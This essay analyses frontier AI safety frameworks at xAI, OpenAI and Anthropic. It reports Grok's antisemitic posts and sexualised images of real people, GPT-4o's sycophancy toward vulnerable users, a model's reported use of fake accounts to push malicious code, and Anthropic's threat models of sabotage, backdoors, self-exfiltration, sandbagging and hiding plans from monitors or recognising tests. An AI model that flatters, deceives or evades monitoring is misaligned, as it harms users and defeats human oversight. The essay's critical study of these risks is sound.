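Outsiders could learn even less about the limit on restricted queries. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered almost none of a broad set of harmful requests, but gives no result for the restricted queries. xAI had described the broad test as covering six languages, but disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that the earlier results covered only the English prompts.

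The November card includes results for the filter meant to catch restricted requests. The filter missed 3% of direct biology requests and none of the direct chemistry requests. When testers added text designed to trick it, it missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so it may answer fewer requests than the filter misses. The miss rate depends heavily on whether the test includes attacks, and xAI's limit did not specify whether it should.

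If people sent Grok 100,000 restricted requests in a year, it could answer nearly 5,000 of them and stay under xAI's 5% limit. Because xAI capped the rate of these answers but not the number, Grok could give twice as many dangerous answers and still comply if users sent twice as many restricted requests.

A determined user can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one answer, and someone who makes 60 has a 95% chance.

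A perfect test result would also leave some risk. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it refuses all of 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Testers who see 300 refusals can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. They cannot rule out a rate just under that, at which the 100,000 requests would still produce about 1,000 answers. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials with no failures. Testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in 100,000, but only 59 to show that a model is under xAI's limit of 1 in 20.

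These calculations wrongly assume that real requests resemble the test items. People who want forbidden answers drop the wordings that fail and share the ones that work. Even if most of the 5,000 answers went to curious students, one good answer to a capable terrorist group could do more harm than all the rest.

### Antisemitic posts and sexualised images

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model. The change had made Grok prone to echoing X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked over insults to President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission.

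xAI had no acceptance limits in force for Grok at the time. In a draft framework from February, xAI (2025) covered only future models not yet in development, and Grok 3 and Grok 4 had both begun training in September 2024. The company had planned to update the draft within three months, but Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in May that it had missed its deadline. It then launched Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the launch came without the usual safety documentation.

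The August limits would probably not have prevented Grok's posts praising Hitler, because they covered requests about biology and chemistry and contradictions detected by MASK, rather than hateful content. A test of the model before release would also have missed the fault, which was in the code around the model. A better safeguard would have been a regression test that fed Grok extremist posts after every change to its code or instructions. The August model card did include an apparently new measure of harm to public debate, a test of political bias on which Grok 4 scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but xAI set no limit for it.

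A few months later, around the start of January 2026, both limits were in force, and X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied. On 9 January, X restricted image generation in replies to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it would stop all users from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state has sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff.

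Neither limit covered this harm. xAI's restricted queries concerned weapons, and an altered photograph does not contradict any of the model's beliefs, as MASK defines belief. xAI had filters for child sexual abuse material, but the November card gives no results for them. xAI could have foreseen the misuse, because Dataconomy had mentioned in May 2025, three months before xAI chose its limits, that Grok would undress photos of women on request.

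xAI's published testing still had a gap after the scandal. In April 2026, xAI stated that Grok 4.20 could call an image generator but reported no test of whether it would make sexual images of real people. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model complied with no requests in a child-safety test, but that model produces only text.

### Numbers and judgement

Other companies' frameworks also had large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion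 would have scored 54%. The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues want a company to state the probability and severity of harm it will accept, and then derive its test thresholds from that. xAI had test thresholds but had not derived them from any stated tolerance for harm.

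There is still a good case for numerical limits. xAI's limit was public, and MASK has 1,000 public questions, so an outsider with access to a model can rerun the test. A manager who wants to launch a model can dispute whether a risk is "acceptable", but not whether a score of 71.9% exceeds a limit of 50%. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 anyway, but critics could quickly point to a broken rule. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible.

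xAI has since removed the numbers. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) mentions neither MASK nor the limit of 1 in 20, and gives no numerical limit in their place. The company will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It does not name who makes that judgement. The passage about benefits outweighing a benchmark's warning is gone too, though a company that relies on overall judgement hardly needs it.

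Parts of the new version are better. xAI now lists expert testing and studies of how much a model helps people do harm as possible evidence. It may also reassess a model after a serious incident, or when a new use of the model within xAI's systems materially increases the risk, which could catch a change like the one in July 2025. Judgement is necessary because no pair of benchmarks can cover every harm. But xAI could have kept numerical limits as launch-blocking tests, added one for sexualised images, and required a named executive to sign any exception.

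In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help with weapons as well as with legitimate research. The model scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, on which human experts had averaged about 22%. Because the framework doesn't give a figure for the threshold, readers now have to take xAI's word that 67.4% is below it, and they cannot tell by how much.

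## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement on the episode. The update had done well in the company's tests, but most of the warning came from a few expert testers who disliked talking to it.

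Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model pursuing human approval above all else, often through flattery or easy agreement. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. That answer was probably harmless, but OpenAI found that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

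### What could block a launch

OpenAI described its review process in a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The table shows the four main checks and how the April update did on them.

| Check | What it covered | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
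| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| Small user trials | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and usage | Users liked it |

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release until someone fixes the problem. It also tested for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but mostly to track progress. It had no deployment test for sycophancy. A person who asks for an opinion on a business plan is not a malicious user, so the blocking tests did not cover flattery.

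### How the changes combined

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The signals measure different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

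The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a candid answer to a weak business plan scores ten points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by four points. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by six, so the model still learns to be candid and a separate test of that change comes out well. With all three, the flattering answer leads by two, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

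The thumbs ratings were reasonable to add, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge the finished model in its user trials. The trials were therefore poorly suited to revealing the problem, because a model that had learned to win approval would win it there too.

### The decision to launch

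Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

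Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions of the risk but says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, but that would mean there was a flaw in the review process.

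OpenAI considered withholding an update with good scores because some testers had a subjective objection. It launched the update anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Neither account names who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but that does not establish who accepted the risk.

The good scores were weaker evidence than they looked. The testers thought the model was flattering people, and the user trials showed that people liked it, but people would also like a model that flattered them successfully. To settle the matter, OpenAI needed to measure whether the model praised bad ideas or agreed with false statements, and its review included no such test.

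OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test in place before the update. Its public guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not brought that work into its launch reviews.

### From release to rollback

The update was fully live for about three days before the rollback began, meaning the replacement of the released version with an earlier one.

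- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completed the release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring and many public complaints, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
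- **Monday 28 April:** It started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** It posted its first statement late at night, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published the longer account.

OpenAI reacted quickly once it decided something was wrong. The prompt change gave it time, and the rollback was what NIST recommends in Manage 2.4 when a system behaves inconsistently with its intended use. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, the independent software developer Willison (2025) compared that account to a good postmortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks.

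Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. That choice may have been defensible, but it meant accepting a known fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI publicly described the restored version simply as more balanced.

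The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The update lasted a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases, and nobody knows how many would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot. But the cases suggest that the risk was much more severe than the jokes about cereal implied.

### What OpenAI promised

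In its May account, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, let volunteers try some models earlier, and list known limitations when announcing updates.

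The first published sycophancy scores came with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5, and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. In early trials with real users, the standard version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

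OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it makes the test result harder to interpret, because a model can learn to avoid the flattery the grader recognises and keep subtler forms. The drop in sycophancy in real conversations is more convincing, although it would have this weakness too if OpenAI measured it with the same grader.

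OpenAI does not regularly include sycophancy scores in its system cards. The cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well still run the test internally to catch regressions, but outsiders cannot use those cards to check whether the flattery has returned.

### Emotional reliance and mental health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its standard safety tests would now cover two related problems: emotional reliance, such as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of friends and family, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work.

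OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report 800 million weekly users, so these percentages would represent 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The next table shows the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies in the two new tests. Each row compares an older and a newer model on the same version of the tests. The results come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6* (2026).

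| Date of results | Older and newer model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August and October versions | 27.3% → 92.6% | 50.7% → 97.6% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (October) and GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.4% → 88.3% | 98.6% → 94.5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant | 88.3% → 99.5% | 94.5% → 93.8% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) and GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 99.1% → 98.1% | 98.9% → 96.1% |

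The tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August 2025 model, so its score of 27.3% could not have blocked the launch. OpenAI had previously said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, but improving on a weak predecessor did not mean that the new model was good enough. However, OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so low initial scores were to be expected and do not represent ordinary conversations.

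The size of the October improvement also depends on how it was measured. Failures fell by about 90% on the automated mental health test, while OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real conversations. Clinicians who rated difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version. All three measures showed improvement, but a company that published only the automated score would have reported the largest one.

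Outsiders also struggle to judge what the tests contain. Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" beyond category names such as "mental health" and "emotional reliance".

In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it did worse than its predecessor on both new tests. The failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. OpenAI called these regressions slight. Early user trials suggested a small improvement on mental health and a deterioration on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low confidence in both results. It disclosed the problem and said it would keep investigating after launch. It did not publish a pass mark, so readers cannot tell what score would have stopped the release.

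By April 2026 the fixed tests had begun to saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a replacement in which software simulates a difficult user and adapts to the model's answers over a long conversation. The grader checks every reply instead of only the last. This fits the harm better because a chatbot can gradually draw someone into a delusion without any single answer looking terrible.

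In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the new self-harm tests, with compliance falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI launched it anyway, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

This was a better argument than the one for launching HH, since the trials measured harmful answers and not just whether people liked the model. But small trials often miss changes in rare events. OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 150 such people. If the share who received a bad answer rose from 1% to 3%, the expected number would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a difference that chance could easily hide. OpenAI gave no sample size for its trial, so its reassurance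 is hard to assess.

A month later, the next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). By then, after incidents with its agents, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that could block the model's wider internal use.

### Whether a tester's unease should stop a launch

Testers can notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it, which is a reason to let them block a launch. But they will often be wrong. People who spend hours with a new model will usually find something to dislike, and a company that stopped for every complaint would release very little.

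Suppose that 5% of updates are harmful, and that testers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, they would correctly object to four and wrongly object to 19, so more than four in five warnings would be false alarms. But OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so testers would raise about one false alarm a year. Even with monthly updates, there would be only two or three. If each one required a week of extra testing, the delay would be minor compared with the harm of releasing a harmful update to 500 million people.

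Automated tests also raise false alarms, but OpenAI does not ignore them for that reason. When GPT-5.2 did poorly on a test about self-harm and images, OpenAI examined the failures by hand and found that the grader had made mistakes. When GPT-5.5 got a low score on hateful content, OpenAI looked into the result and found that the test included requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI allows. Warnings from experienced testers should be investigated at least as carefully.

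For HH, such a check might have taken a few days. The testers could have collected the conversations that bothered them and run the same prompts through the old and new versions. Other staff, not told which version wrote each answer, could then have judged whether it was honest about the user's idea. Asking them which answer they preferred would not have worked, because users had already preferred the flattering one. If the check had confirmed the problem, the prompts would have become OpenAI's first launch test for sycophancy.

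Giving any one tester a permanent veto would go too far. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and judging tone is at least as subjective as judging care. The Model Behavior team had also spent years making the chatbot warmer, so its members were not neutral about how it should sound. It seems better to let testers impose a short delay, and then require a named executive to answer their objection in writing before the release goes ahead.

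That executive should preferably not be responsible for the number of users. A false alarm hurts the team launching the product through delay and lost growth, but users bear most of the harm if a real alarm is ignored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. One goal was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with that target has a strong reason to trust the results of a user trial over a tester's concerns.

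OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' judgement is therefore good but hard to verify. System cards describe models the company has released, so if testers have since stopped an update, the public would probably never have heard of it.

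## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

OpenAI publishes mostly test results when it releases a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, in which it argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It shows fuller versions of these reports to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, though often for different reasons.

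### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. The author states a conclusion, breaks it into claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. For example, a landlord's safety case for a gas heater might claim that the burner is clean, the flue is clear and the alarm works. A tenant who finds a dead battery in the alarm knows which claim has failed.

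A safety case suits harms that have no accident record and no single good test. xAI set a limit on dishonesty without explaining how a dishonest model would cause a disaster, whereas a safety case has to include the steps in between. But an argument has no pass mark, so reasonable people can disagree about whether it shows that a risk is "low".

### From the pilot to the February 2026 report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The report, published on 28 October 2025, examined whether Claude might act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic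 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and notes that Anthropic extended the conclusion to future models within a specified scope.

Two Anthropic employees outside the main writing team, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version because it could help people misuse the models or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR and Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team saw all the removed text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR said at the time that its methods would not yet hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

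In February 2026 Anthropic published two more reports, one of them on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the redacted passages and a draft of the internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

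The other was a broader Risk Report, with a section on automated research and development (R&D). The worry is that AI could take over the research in some field, including AI itself, and speed it up so much that people can't keep control. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model was very low.

In May, METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had also shown that people answering such surveys misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The most serious objection was to the reasoning, because a model can greatly speed up research before it can replace the researchers.

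METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Using this later evidence was reasonable for a reviewer writing in May, but Anthropic had to decide in February, before anyone had months of experience with the model.

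### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The report's longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called "Model 2", which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release.

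Anthropic considered eight ways a model could cause disaster. It might deliberately do weak work on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It might hide backdoors in code for later models to use, or corrupt their training data. It might copy itself outside the company, or keep running inside it unnoticed. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

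For these pathways, Anthropic separated misalignment it knew about from misalignment it might have missed. Missed misalignment could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour almost everywhere, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular circumstances. In each case, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. The table lists the eight claims and the basis for each.

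| | Claim | Grounds or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | They cannot reliably plan and act against Anthropic's wishes without leaving signs |
| 2 | Known misalignment has a low expected harm | The bad behaviour seen so far came from models trying too hard to finish a task |
| 3 | Severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely | Earlier models showed none, and models that Anthropic trained to be misaligned were easy to spot |
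| 4 | Severe context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic has missed has a low expected harm | Similar but weaker evidence, and a model would have to get many steps right |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably try several times, and monitoring would catch at least one attempt |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Anthropic relies more on this misalignment being very unlikely |
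| 7 | Anthropic has considered the important pathways | Staff looked for others and found none that mattered as much |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people would want to |

Almost everything else in the argument depends on models being unable to hide their plans from the monitors. Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for sabotage and found none. If a model could hide its plans, finding none would be only weak evidence of good intentions.

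The eight claims are therefore less independent than they look in a list. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if there is a 5% chance that the model is much better at hiding than anyone thinks, and each safeguard would fail half the time in that case, the overall chance rises to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.125, or about 0.7%. That is seven times as high, and most of it comes from the 5% possibility that the first claim is wrong.

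The argument about repeated attempts is stronger. It uses the same arithmetic that counted against xAI's limit on restricted queries, but here repeated attempts help the defender. If monitoring catches only 20% of sabotage attempts, a model that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 1% chance of escaping notice. But the attempts would not be independent if the model had found a blind spot, because it could use it every time. Some harms, such as a model copying itself out of the company, need only one success, and Anthropic makes a separate argument about those. Sabotage is even harder to detect when a model is generally half-hearted about safety research, because there may be no single event for a monitor to catch.

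Anthropic also disclosed lapses that bear on these claims. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz picks out several, including agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which would make that reasoning less informative to monitors.

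In the report's section on weapons, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this the most serious disclosure in the report. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Estimates of residual risk assume that safeguards are running, so someone needs to check this.

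### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude agents got into real systems during tests.

The change is hard to interpret without numbers. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 10,000 chance, and they would want very different responses. The change also had little visible effect at the time, since Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

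Anthropic listed four limitations:

- models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes;
- their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow;
- models might recognise tests more often than it believes;
- some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

All four would make the true risk higher than the estimate, and they could easily occur together. For example, a larger model might suddenly become better both at recognising tests and at hiding what it does in them. This makes the four more worrying than unrelated errors, some of which might cancel out.

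The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A capable model may well find gaps in a long argument, but Claude's review is weak evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

### When every test is too easy

Developers use some tests to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. Such a test works only while the model fails it. Once the model completes nearly every task, testers know that it is at least that capable, but not how much more it could do.

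In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results (METR, 2026). It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had chosen poorly which measures of success and which information to prioritise on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on the general trend in capabilities and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information.

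Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. In August it rated the risk from automated research "low", but ai.rud.is notes that it had little confidence in the rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Harder tests help, but models soon catch up with them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. On new, harder tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test with tasks twice as long as the best model can manage today will be within reach in under four months. Building a replacement is slow, partly because someone has to find out how long each task takes a person.

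### When the model knows it is a test

A test of behaviour raises a different problem, because the model may notice the test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests, and testers give it 200 scenarios. If it recognises half of them, it will misbehave in about ten, and the testers will estimate a rate of 5%, half the true figure. If it recognises 99% of them, it has an 82% chance of a perfect score, even though its real-world behaviour is the same.

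Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers tested them after an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not carry over at all if the models recognised the test.

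Anthropic believes its alignment assessment is robust to this problem. Besides using staged tests, it monitors how its staff's agents behave in daily work, which is valuable evidence because the work is real. But a model that suspected monitoring everywhere could behave well there too, so this evidence also depends on what the model can hide.

### METR's verdicts in October and November

On 20 October METR published its review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods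 would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

METR and Anthropic reached the same rating, but METR's reason will not hold for as long. Good monitoring that keeps a risk low may also do so for the next model, but if the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, the assurance weakens with each more capable model Anthropic trains.

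Two weeks later METR turned to automated research. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below its early warning threshold, which was double the rate of progress before AI assistance. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

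METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both findings can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning well before the risk becomes high. The measurement of 1.97 was too rough to show whether the models had crossed it, so a company that wants an early warning should treat a result that close as one. Reading 1.97 as "not yet" treats the threshold much as xAI treated its limit when Grok 4.1 scored 49%.

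METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration as of October, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an index combining benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

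Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The benchmarks behind the index were increasingly saturated, so the measure was becoming less precise just when Anthropic most needed to know whether it had passed two.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

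METR worked under quite different terms for its two autumn reviews. For the misalignment review, it read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

Anthropic's veto matters even though it went unused, because outsiders might never have known about a review that Anthropic blocked. A reviewer who wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften criticism before anyone asks. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

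For the work on automated research, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

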